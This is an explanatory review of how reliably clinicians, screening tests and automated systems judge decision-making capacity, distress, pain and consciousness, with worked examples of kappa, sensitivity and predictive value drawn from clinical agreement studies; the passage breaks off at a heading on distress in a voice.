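# How reliably automated systems can judge human incapacity, distress and consciousness

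## What is being judged, and what does an accuracy figure mean?

A vulnerability state is a condition that leaves a person less able to protect their own interests. Doctors, nurses and carers have to recognise such states, and machines are now used to do so too. Three states matter most for care robots, patient monitors, chatbots and content moderation systems: incapacity, which is the inability to make a particular decision; distress, which includes pain; and impaired consciousness. A claim that a machine detects one of these with "90% accuracy" means little unless we know how the state was defined and who decided which answers were right.

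*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulation of a robot that reminds a resident of an assisted-living flat to take a medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the resident has still not taken the dose. It can report this to an off-site care worker, log the missed dose, or remind the resident again. The program scores logging as good for the resident's autonomy, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. This assumption is the difficult part, because a resident who thought about the side effects and refused has made a decision, while one who forgot what the medicine was for may not have. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a relative of a care-home resident said of a robot faced with a refusal of therapy,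 "It should motivate but not decide." Most people would agree, as long as the resident is able to decide.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot that they can't see the point of going on. The chatbot has only the text, which could come from a person planning suicide or from one worn out by a bad week. In a hospital, a patient with a brain injury is connected to a monitor. The patient's eyes are open, but they don't respond when a nurse asks them to squeeze her hand. They may be unaware, or aware but unable to move.

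Every one of these systems can err in two directions. A miss is a failure to detect a state that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a state that is absent. A miss leaves a confused or suicidal person without help. A false alarm can take a decision away from somebody entitled to make it, or bring an unwanted intervention. (With consciousness, researchers usually treat awareness as the thing to detect, so there a miss is an aware patient whom the examiner judges unaware.)

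### Three states that nobody observes directly

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the decision "at the material time". They are unable to make it if they cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. Retaining the information only briefly can be enough. The Act also forbids concluding that a person lacks capacity merely from their age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead to unjustified assumptions.

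Clinicians usually test a slightly different set of four abilities: understanding, appreciating, reasoning and expressing a choice. The first two are easy to confuse, and *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* uses a drug trial to show the difference. A person might show that they understand random allocation by comparing it to a coin flip, and that they appreciate it by saying that they themselves could get either the drug or the placebo. The same person may be able to decide whether to join a one-off interview study but not whether to join the drug trial.

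An assessor cannot directly observe whether a patient weighed the information, and has to infer it from the patient's answers. According to *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research*, scores on standard cognitive tests are not sufficient to determine capacity, and in some cases no reliable decision about it may be possible.

Distress is a subjective feeling. *Psychosocial screening and assessment in oncology and palliative care settings* reproduces a definition by US cancer specialists, who describe distress as an unpleasant emotional experience that may interfere with coping and that "extends along a continuum" from ordinary sadness and fear to disabling depression or panic. There is no natural point on this continuum where distress begins, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cutoff. On the specialists' own instrument, the distress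 thermometer, patients rate their own distress from 0 to 10.

Pain raises the same difficulty more sharply. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives the current definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain, which describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that either goes with real or threatened injury to the body or feels like one that does. The notes to the definition add that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain. While the association was drafting this text, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues objected that its older definition had confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. A grimace, a raised heart rate and a spoken complaint are evidence of pain, but they are distinct from the pain itself.

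Doctors describe consciousness in terms of arousal (being awake) and awareness. A disorder of consciousness is a lasting state after brain injury in which awareness is absent or reduced. In coma, the patient has neither arousal nor awareness. In the vegetative state, which many clinicians now call unresponsive wakefulness, the eyes open and sleep alternates with waking, but the patient shows no awareness. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes or obeying a simple command. Crying is an ambiguous sign of awareness. *Can she hear me?* notes that patients in the vegetative state may grimace or cry, and that many clinicians consider this a reflex.

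A diagnosis of vegetative state is based on the examiner seeing no signs of awareness. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* attributes a high rate of errors to this reliance on negative evidence, and notes that the distinction between the two states depends on whether the evaluator interprets a movement as purposeful or involuntary. Brain recordings show that some patients with no signs of awareness at the bedside are aware, which is called covert consciousness.

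The states overlap, but evidence about one is weak evidence about another. *Admission to intensive care*, which is about very old patients, notes that a conscious patient may lack capacity, and that people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment may still have the capacity to take part in decisions about their treatment goals.

### Agreeing and being right

Reliability here is whether assessors who judge the same person reach the same answer, and validity is whether that answer is right. Two examiners who give spoken commands to a deaf patient will agree that the patient does not respond, and both may wrongly conclude that the patient is unaware. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct, but if two assessors contradict each other about the same patient at the same moment, one of them is wrong.

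Researchers check validity against a reference standard, the judgement or measurement they treat as correct. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the main set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error. For many diseases the reference standard is independent of the test. For example, a radiologist reads a scan, and a pathologist later examines the tissue.

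The three vulnerability states have no reference standard comparable to a pathologist's diagnosis. Studies of capacity assessment usually have to compare one clinician's opinion with another's, often about the same interview. Studies of distress can use a questionnaire or a psychiatric interview, both of which rely on the person's own account. Studies of consciousness usually use a more careful bedside examination, which still relies on behaviour. A good score against such a standard shows that a system agrees with the assessors, and how closely it tracks the state itself depends on how good they were. An imperfect standard can make a test look better or worse than it is, according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*.

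### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Because the standard is so often another person's opinion, the first thing to measure is inter-rater agreement, how often independent assessors reach the same judgement about the same person. The raw percentage misleads. Suppose that two assessors each judge the same 100 patients, with these results:

| | Assessor B: incapacity | Assessor B: capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
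| Assessor A: incapacity | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Assessor A: capacity | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 patients out of 100, and each finds capacity in 90% of patients. Two people who chose at random, saying "capacity" 90% of the time, would both say "capacity" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "incapacity" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree in 82% of cases by chance alone.

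The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It divides the agreement that the assessors achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

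Correcting agreement figures for chance matters in real studies. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of notes on a University of York website, discusses a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If each reviewer called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Without knowing the actual percentage, a reader cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed more often than they would have by chance.

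Kappa also has a weakness, because it falls when nearly all the cases are of one kind, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. All but one of the agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the paper changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. Likewise, the 90% agreement in the capacity example would give a kappa of 0.80 if it were made up of 45 agreed findings of incapacity and 45 of capacity.

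Some researchers conclude that kappa is unfair to assessors who work where the state being judged is uncommon. They are partly right, and it is certainly unsafe to compare kappas from a memory clinic and a general ward as if only the assessors differed. But the low kappa in the example also reflects real disagreement about incapacity. At least one assessor found incapacity in 15 patients, and both found it in only 5 of them. The 90% agreement comes mostly from patients in whom neither assessor found incapacity.

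Verbal labels for kappa deserve little weight. A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on the common scale of Landis and Koch but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* applies both scales. Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes, but people who use the labels tend to leave this out.

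### Scoring a test or a machine

Now suppose a study uses assessor A as the reference standard and scores assessor B against it. B agrees with A on 90 of 100 patients but detects only 5 of the 10 whom A found to lack capacity. A machine that printed "has capacity" for every patient would also score 90%, yet it would detect none of the 10. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms, which is why studies report other figures.

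For the distress thermometer in cancer patients, *Protocol for a cluster randomized study* quotes a median sensitivity of 0.83 and a median specificity of 0.68 at the usual cut-off of 4. The first three rows below apply those values to an invented clinic of 300 patients, 100 of whom are distressed according to the reference standard.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the state whom the test detects | 83 of the 100 distressed patients score 4 or more: 83% |
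| Specificity | Share of people without the state whom the test correctly passes over | 136 of the other 200 score below 4: 68% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the state | The test flags 147 patients, and 83 of them are distressed: 56% |
| Calibration | How well scores or stated probabilities match what is found in the people the system is used on | Of 50 patients to whom a system gives a 20% chance of distress, about 10 should prove distressed |
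| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a person with the state scores above a person without it | With an AUC of 0.94, the person with the state has the higher score in 94 of 100 random pairs |

The clinic's 17 misses and 64 false alarms come from the same cut-off. Raising it would reduce the false alarms but cause more misses. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the state is, and drops steeply when the state is rare.

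AUC needs no cut-off, because it measures only how often the test scores a person with the condition above a person without it, counting ties as half. *Effects of expanded adverse childhood experiences* reports an AUC of 0.94 for the Japanese version of the K6, six questions about symptoms over the past 30 days, as a detector of mood and anxiety disorders. A hospital can't tell from a high AUC how many misses or false alarms to expect at the cut-off it chooses. AUC doesn't measure calibration either. If a well-calibrated system halved all its stated probabilities, it would rank people exactly as before but understate every risk. This matters a great deal for a chatbot that must decide whether a one-in-five chance of danger justifies asking a question.

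Bossuyt and colleagues say that a test's sensitivity and specificity change with the setting, how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how the reference standard is defined. The medians for the thermometer, a single question answered on a scale of 0 to 10, summarize sensitivities from 0.5 to 1.0 and specificities from 0.36 to 0.98.

The choice of participants matters as much. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that guides people with dementia through taking their medicine, and report a first trial with 12 healthy adults. Starting with healthy adults was a sensible precaution, and they do not assume that their findings carry over to people with dementia. But a trial without confused participants cannot measure sensitivity, the share of confused people whom a system correctly identifies. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for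 diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and 36 co-authors, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to the older STARD checklist, and encourages developers to describe their datasets and how they evaluated the system.

### When the state itself changes

A person's state often changes, but all these measures treat it as one fixed fact that the assessors get either right or wrong. Cortese, Riganello and colleagues (2015), in *Coma recovery scale-r*, reviewed 342 examinations of 19 patients, 7 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and 12 in a minimally conscious state. Two experienced examiners had tested each patient together, in the mornings and afternoons over 13 weeks, using the standard bedside scale. Both groups scored higher in the morning. Among the patients with a vegetative diagnosis, the estimated probability of showing signs compatible with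 minimal consciousness was 30% in the morning and 9.5% in the afternoon.

Cortese and colleagues think the patients' own functioning probably changed during the day, and do not blame the scale or the examiners. The sample is small and the rehabilitation programme was not designed to test this, but careless scoring would be unlikely to favour the morning so consistently. *Healthier rhythm, healthier brain?* describes one patient whose diagnosis switched back and forth over five repeated assessments: vegetative, vegetative, minimally conscious, vegetative and minimally conscious.

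Suicidal thoughts can change as quickly. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes a study in which 54 people who had recently attempted suicide rated these thoughts four times a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation. Capacity also fluctuates substantially in critically ill patients, so *Admission to intensive care* advises assessing it repeatedly.

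Two assessors who see the same person some hours apart may therefore disagree and both be right. Kappa still counts this as disagreement, so a study meant to measure only the assessors must have them judge the same moment, either together or from a recording. Timing also matters when a machine replaces one assessor, and under the checklist of Bossuyt and colleagues, authors should report the time between the test and the reference standard. If a monitor indicates awareness at 10 a.m. and the reference diagnosis was made at 3 p.m. the day before, the study may record an error even though both results were correct at the time.

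## How far do clinicians agree on who can decide for themselves?

Clinicians judge decision-making capacity by talking to a patient about a decision the patient faces. Two clinicians who use the same structured interview usually agree. They agree much less often when each relies on their own methods. Doctors on ordinary wards also overlook many patients who lack capacity.

### One decision, four abilities

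The most widely used structured interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed it in the United States in the 1990s and based it on what American courts required of patients who made treatment decisions. It usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*. The assessor finds out the patient's diagnosis, the recommended treatment and the alternatives beforehand, then explains them to the patient and asks questions about them.

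Suppose a 78-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat and her doctor recommends a blood-thinning tablet. It would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of a serious bleed. The alternative is to take nothing.

To test understanding, the assessor asks her to repeat the explanation in her own words. She has understood if she says that the tablet protects her from a stroke but could make her bleed badly after a fall. But a poor answer may only reflect a poor memory. The tool depends heavily on verbal recall, which can put people with dementia at a disadvantage, according to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*.

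Appreciation is whether a patient accepts that the facts apply to her. She might explain the risk of stroke correctly and still insist that the hospital has mixed up her heart tracing with someone else's.

To test her reasoning, the assessor asks how she compared the two options and what each would mean for her daily life. She might say that she falls most weeks and fears a bleed more than a stroke, which is a coherent reason to refuse. If she said she was refusing the tablet because she wanted above all to avoid a stroke, the assessor would have grounds to doubt her reasoning. Finally, she has to express a choice without repeatedly switching between yes and no.

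She can refuse the tablet and still score well on all four abilities. The assessor scores each ability on a short scale, but the tool has no total score or pass mark, so somebody still has to decide whether she has capacity.

A person can have some of the four abilities and lack others. *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients* (Owen and colleagues, 2013) compared 125 medical and 164 psychiatric patients in London, all of whom could express a choice. Most patients with poor understanding lacked capacity in both groups. But among patients with good understanding, 13% of the medical patients (12 people) and 39% of the psychiatric patients (48 people) also lacked capacity. All 12 medical patients reasoned poorly, and 45 of the 48 psychiatric patients had poor appreciation. The clinician who scored the abilities also made the final judgement, so the scores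 and the judgement were bound to agree to some extent. Even so, an assessor or a machine that checked only whether people could repeat an explanation would have missed all 60 of these patients.

### Agreement with a shared interview

Most agreement studies have several assessors judge one recorded conversation. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005), two researchers separately interviewed each of 55 newly admitted patients at the Maudsley Hospital in London, 1 to 7 days apart. Both used the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and neither knew the other's judgement. Because the patients were already on medication, the alternative discussed was no treatment.

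Three consultant psychiatrists and a consultant psychologist then judged patients' capacity from transcripts of the MacCAT-T interviews, using the definition of incapacity in the bill that became the Mental Capacity Act. They had only the transcripts for the first set of interviews, but for the second they also had a summary of about 200 words on each patient's reason for admission, psychiatric history and risk of harm. The researchers also asked a member of the ward team, usually a nurse, for an opinion on each patient.

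| Who was compared | What they based their judgement on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two interviewers | Separate interviews on different days | 0.82 |
| First interviewer and the four clinicians | Transcripts alone for the clinicians | 0.60 (mean) |
| Second interviewer and the four clinicians | Transcripts and case summaries for the clinicians | 0.84 (mean) |
| Interviewers and ward staff | Structured interview against everyday knowledge of the patient | 0.51 (mean) |

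The two interviewers agreed on 50 of the 55 patients (91%). Some of the five disagreements may reflect real changes in the patients between interviews. Each interviewer judged that a little under half of the patients lacked capacity, so the same two people might get a lower kappa in a clinic where few patients do.

Assessors agreed much more when they had the case summaries. Kappas between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 without them and from 0.71 to 1.00 with them. Cairns and colleagues think the extra information was the most likely reason, but the clinicians had also practised on the first set. It's unclear whether the summaries made the judgements more accurate. A note about earlier admissions and risk could help clinicians interpret an odd answer, or it could lead them all to the same verdict whatever the patient said. This matters for language models too, because they usually receive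 a capacity case as text.

Results on general medical wards are similar. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, recorded interviews with 40 acute medical inpatients and had a panel of experts judge the transcripts. The mean kappa was 0.76. The experts disagreed mainly about borderline patients, whose cognitive and interview scores fell between those of patients unanimously judged capable and those of patients unanimously judged incapable.

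*Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers that used 29 different assessment tools between them. In five studies where assessors used the same tool, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, with a median of 0.81. The reviewers point out that this is higher than the agreement among radiologists reading mammograms or cardiologists reading exercise heart tracings. Six other studies compared the judgment of a researcher using a tool with the clinician's own view of the patient. The median kappa in these was 0.45, and in all six the clinicians found fewer patients incapable than the researchers did.

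*Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) updates the evidence with 20 studies since 2006. Ten of them measured agreement, and eight of those ten reported figures of 0.85 or more. The paper's meta-analysis pooled symptom scores but not agreement, so there is no combined kappa. Some of the ten figures are correlations between scores, which can be high even if one assessor is consistently stricter than the other. Only three of the 20 studies had blinded evaluators.

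The usual design also makes agreement easier. In the Greek study, three consultants each interviewed 13 patients and listened to recordings of the other 26. A consultant listening to a recording hears the same explanation and follow-up questions as the interviewer, and cannot ask anything else. Cairns and colleagues expected much of the variation between clinicians in ordinary practice to come from how they conduct the interview, so their own 0.82 is more impressive than a higher figure from a shared recording.

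Even the tool's wording can vary, because users fill in the medical facts for each treatment. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, a review of instruments for research consent, warns that reliability shown for one version may not apply to versions that other people write.

### The same interview, judged freely

Clinicians can disagree about capacity even when they watch the same interview. Marson's team studied this in *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997). Five physicians watched videotapes of a standardised consent interview with 16 healthy older adults and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians came from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology, had experience assessing people with dementia, and did not know who had the diagnosis. Each judged every person competent or incompetent to consent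 to treatment.

The five physicians reached 98% agreement on the healthy adults but only 56% on the patients, with a kappa of 0.14 that was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians differed significantly in their judgements of the patients. All five had watched the same answers to the same questions, so they differed in how they judged those answers.

Part of the gap between 0.14 and the Maudsley figure of 0.82 probably comes from differences between the patients. People with mild Alzheimer's disease often understand only some of the information, so many of them are near the boundary between having and lacking capacity. An acute psychiatric ward has more patients who are clearly on one side or the other. The Maudsley panel also worked from a written definition of incapacity and had briefly discussed how to apply it. Nobody has run the two studies on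 the same patients, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap each factor explains.

### Missed incapacity on the wards

Clinicians can disagree about a patient's capacity only after someone has questioned it. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (2009), Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues studied 195 people admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were plainly incapable, for example because they were unconscious or couldn't recall their own name. A senior psychiatrist assessed the other 157 and found that 14 lacked capacity. The table compares the ward staff's judgements and the results of two standard tests with the psychiatrist's opinion. Its counts are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

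| Assessor or test | Detected, of 14 patients without capacity | Wrongly judged incapable, of 143 with capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Resident (junior doctor) | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse | 7 | 8 |
| Chief resident | 8 | 5 |
| Silberfeld questionnaire (capacity test based on short stories) | 5 | 12 |
| Mini-Mental State Examination (short test of memory and thinking) | 8 | 16 |

The residents had a specificity of 96.5%, but five of the ten patients they thought incapable were capable in the psychiatrist's view. The numbers are small, and the reference standard was one psychiatrist, though one who worked from a guideline and did not know what the ward staff had said.

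A cognitive test cannot determine whether a patient has capacity. One patient scored 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination but refused investigation of a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs, and the psychiatrist judged that she lacked capacity. Sixteen other patients had low scores but intact capacity.

Fassassi and colleagues recommend that the team decide jointly. They report that the majority view of the resident, chief resident and nurse identified 11 of the 14 incapable patients (79%). This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because a majority needs at least two correct votes per patient, or 22 for 11 patients, and the three staff members had only 20 correct detections between them. Some data may have been missing. Asking several people is still sensible, but this study doesn't establish how much it helps.

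Awareness of the law does not seem to have stopped clinicians from underestimating incapacity. *Overestimating patients' capacity* describes a survey, carried out after the Mental Capacity Act, in which senior nurses thought that 21% of medical patients lacked capacity. Earlier research had found much higher rates, and the article concludes that senior staff persistently underestimate incapacity. But the earlier researchers used stricter criteria, so part of the gap may be a difference in standards. Okai and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that structured tools find too much incapacity and the treating clinicians are sometimes right.

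Clinicians also seem to choose the wrong patients to assess. Jayes, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *How do health and social care professionals in England and Wales assess*, reviewed 20 studies of everyday practice and found evidence that staff often formally assessed capacity only when a patient disagreed with their advice. If the woman with the irregular heartbeat accepts her tablet, probably nobody will ask whether she understood what it was for. If she refuses, staff will question her capacity, and some may count the refusal itself as evidence against it. This habit leads staff to miss incapacity in patients who agree with them and to wrongly find it in patients who don't.

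The same review found other practices that depart further from the four abilities. Some professionals inferred incapacity from a diagnosis of dementia or learning disability. Some judged whether a person could live independently at home instead of whether the person could decide where to live. More than a quarter of 52 old-age psychiatrists did not routinely assess different decisions separately. Staff discussing a move to a nursing home sometimes called it "somewhere where you can get a bit more help", which makes it hard for a patient to weigh the option. Across studies, the share of assessments that appeared to consider the legal criteria ranged from 47% to 100%.

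Practice is at least as varied in New Zealand and Australia, where no legislation gives clear guidance on how to assess capacity. *Decision-making capacity assessments in New Zealand and Australia* (2023) reviewed 33 articles. In a survey of New Zealand doctors, 6% of hospital doctors and 16% of general practitioners said they used a capacity protocol, and 9% of the hospital doctors said they relied on informal conversation and intuition. The review also covers work by Purser and Rosenfeld, a legal scholar and a geriatrician, who argue that the outcome may depend more on who does the assessment than on the patient's abilities. Neither review measured agreement directly, but assessors who ask about different things, and sometimes don't ask at all, can't be expected to agree as well as the Maudsley interviewers did.

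### Where assessors draw the line

Training everyone to use one interview would remove much of this variation. It would not settle how good a patient's answers have to be.

After the Maudsley panel had finished, its members met to discuss the patients they had disagreed about, mostly over reasoning and appreciation. The woman with the irregular heartbeat, for example, might say early in the interview that the tracing is probably hers, and ten minutes later that it can't be. The more lenient members thought even a temporary glimpse of insight showed a patient could, at some level, appreciate the facts. The stricter members thought any significant fluctuation meant impaired capacity. Both sides had read the same words but disagreed about how much inconsistency a person may show and still keep the right to decide.

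Cairns and colleagues favour a sliding scale, on which an assessor demands more of a patient when the decision could do more harm. Many people think about risk this way, but it means that the woman, with the same abilities, could pass the test if she accepts the tablet and fail it if she refuses. The verdict also depends on how bad the assessor thinks a stroke would be compared with a bleed, and the woman may see that differently. Even with the sliding scale, the panel remained divided over two of the 55 patients. The legal presumption that adults have capacity also sets no threshold for how much inconsistency is enough to overturn it.

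The choice of threshold can greatly change how many patients are judged to lack capacity. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* applied two sets of cut-offs to the same patients' scores. With cut-offs based on the scores of healthy people, 31 patients (84%) fell short on at least one ability. With cut-offs based on expert judgement, 23 (62%) did. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a larger difference among 215 Irish inpatients. A very low cut-off on the MacCAT-T classed about 2% of them as wholly incapable, while the Irish legal criteria classed 35% as lacking capacity. Even if two assessors agreed perfectly when applying either rule (a kappa of 1), the choice of rule would still change the outcome for about 70 people.

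Assessors' shared values are hardest to notice when they judge appreciation. The woman might say that her mother had the same heartbeat and lived to 95, so she doesn't believe she is in danger. An assessor could call this denial, or poor but ordinary reasoning from family experience. The two Maudsley interviewers agreed better on appreciation than on understanding or reasoning, although critics had expected it to be difficult to score. The interviewers may have measured it well, or they may have shared an idea of what a sensible patient believes. If appreciation comes to mean accepting the diagnosis, a patient who disputes the diagnosis can hardly pass. In one study reviewed by Okai and colleagues, the standard of capacity required insight into one's own disorder, and only 5% of 40 voluntary psychiatric patients met it.

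Measuring agreement between assessors can't reveal a bias they all share. Two studies in the 2024 review found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to be judged to have capacity. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for diagnosis, self-harm and substance misuse, though the adjusted analysis had less statistical power. Most earlier studies found no link with ethnicity. The reviewers want more research on possible bias among assessors.

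Easy cases also inflate the figures. If Marson's team had reported one percentage for all 45 people on the tapes, including the healthy adults would have raised agreement from 56% to about 71%. In Lausanne, the residents detected 5 of 14 incapable patients, but adding the 38 who were plainly incapable would raise the count to 43 of 52, a sensitivity of 83%.

Marcó-García and colleagues acknowledge that their studies did not report the sources of disagreement, so the effect of borderline cases is unknown. They argue that this is unlikely to matter much, because professionals agree about most patients. That agreement is a fair defence against the charge that capacity assessment is merely subjective, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs an assessment, because clinicians seldom request one for a patient whose capacity is obvious. Members of the Lausanne team disagreed with each other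 about 22 patients, and the psychiatrist found that 11 of these lacked capacity. Only 14 patients in the whole group lacked capacity, so disagreement among the staff was a better warning of incapacity than any one member's opinion.

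## How well do observers judge distress and pain?

People in pain or distress usually know that they are, so researchers usually use self-report as the reference standard for an observer's judgement. This is typically a rating from 0 to 10 for pain and a questionnaire for distress. Studies of capacity have no comparable standard, because a patient who can't weigh a decision may not notice.

Even adults who can speak for themselves don't always report what they feel. *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* gathers people's reasons for giving doctors a lower pain rating. Some lowered their rating because they believed they tolerated pain better than others. One deferred to the doctor, who "knows more than I do about what is wrong with me". *Assessment and Treatment of Pain in Hospitalized Children*, a survey at a children's hospital, warns that people may have played down pain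 for fear that complaining would affect their care, since the interviewers were nurses from the pain team. Someone who expects to lose a job or be kept in hospital for disclosing suicidal thoughts has a stronger reason to conceal them.

Infants can't report pain, and people with advanced dementia may not understand a question about it, so someone else has to judge their pain for them. In the children's hospital survey, caregivers answered more than 80% of the interviews because many of the patients were too young or too sick. Researchers can compare such judgements with self-report in patients who are able to answer, but not in those for whom the judgements matter most.

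### The same tape, two diagnoses

In 1971 the British psychiatrist R. E. Kendell and colleagues showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two audiences disagreed widely about some patients. The Americans had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness and much of what they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

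The earlier *Cross-National Study of Diagnosis of the Mental Disorders* compared patients in a New York and a London hospital and found that those with similar symptoms mostly received similar diagnoses. But when patients had a marked disturbance of mood and little disorganisation, the New York staff tended to diagnose schizophrenia and the London staff depression or mania. European psychiatrists also differed from one another. When psychiatrists in London, Paris and Munich watched tapes of 27 London patients, they had similar concepts of schizophrenia but very different concepts of manic-depressive illness.

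Everyone in these audiences had seen the same interview, so the patients' answers can't explain the differences. Psychiatrists who trained together may agree very well, so a study confined to New York could have reported high agreement and missed these differences.

The American Psychiatric Association responded to such findings in 1980 with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-III, which gave explicit criteria for each disorder. The current criteria for major depression, for example, require at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Researchers also wrote structured interviews, which tell the interviewer what to ask.

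People who use the same structured interview agree fairly well. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* quotes kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 between raters for the SCID, one of the best-known structured interviews. But a structured interview may still disagree with ordinary clinical diagnosis. In *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis*, Erdman, Klein and colleagues (1987) had lay interviewers question 220 psychiatric patients and compared the results with the diagnoses in the patients' charts. Kappa averaged 0.14 across 13 categories. The chart diagnoses may have been made carelessly, or the fixed questions may have missed what the clinicians knew, but nobody can tell which without a better standard.

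### What a kappa of 0.28 means

The field trials of DSM-5, the manual's fifth edition, were unusually realistic. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, then completed a checklist of symptoms. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. The researchers included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

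For major depression in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. The criteria had not changed since the previous edition. The pooled kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was 0.67.

One site in Houston tested both diagnoses on the same patients. The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the first two.

| Houston site | Major depression | PTSD |
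|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Estimated share of patients with the diagnosis | 36% | 42% |
| Chance that the second clinician makes the diagnosis if the first did | 52% | 82% |
| Chance that the second clinician makes it if the first did not | 27% | 13% |

When one clinician diagnosed depression, a colleague therefore had only about an even chance of agreeing. The two diagnoses were about equally common here, so rarity can't explain the gap in kappa.

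The trial's investigators attribute the low agreement on depression partly to overlapping disorders. If one clinician diagnoses depression, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, and another thinks that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree only about PTSD. This explanation is plausible for Houston, where most patients had more than one disorder. But the kappa for depression was also 0.28 in children and adolescents, and only an estimated 4% of patients had PTSD at one of the two sites behind that figure. The investigators also point to how varied depressed patients are. Under the five-of-nine rule, two people with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common.

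Critics objected to the trial's standard for reliability before the results appeared. The trial's investigators call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good", but the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* points out that researchers who studied children's skin lesions had described 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". By either standard, a kappa of 0.28 is low for a diagnosis that doctors make every day. The investigators suggest that a single assessment may not be enough for some disorders, since another interview often brings out new information.

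Most of the higher figures for agreement between clinicians in psychiatry come from easier tests. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports substantial agreement on depression under the World Health Organization's current manual, ICD-11. However, *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the two clinicians in those reliability studies attended the same interview. Agreement can be lower when the patient is interviewed again. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, diagnoses of a disorder of sexual interest and arousal made from a recording of a structured interview matched the original ones in 95% of cases (kappa 0.89). When the women answered the same questions in a second interview, the match fell to 85% (kappa 0.69). A chatbot that holds its own conversation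 with a patient is in the same position as the second interviewer.

### Distress in a voice

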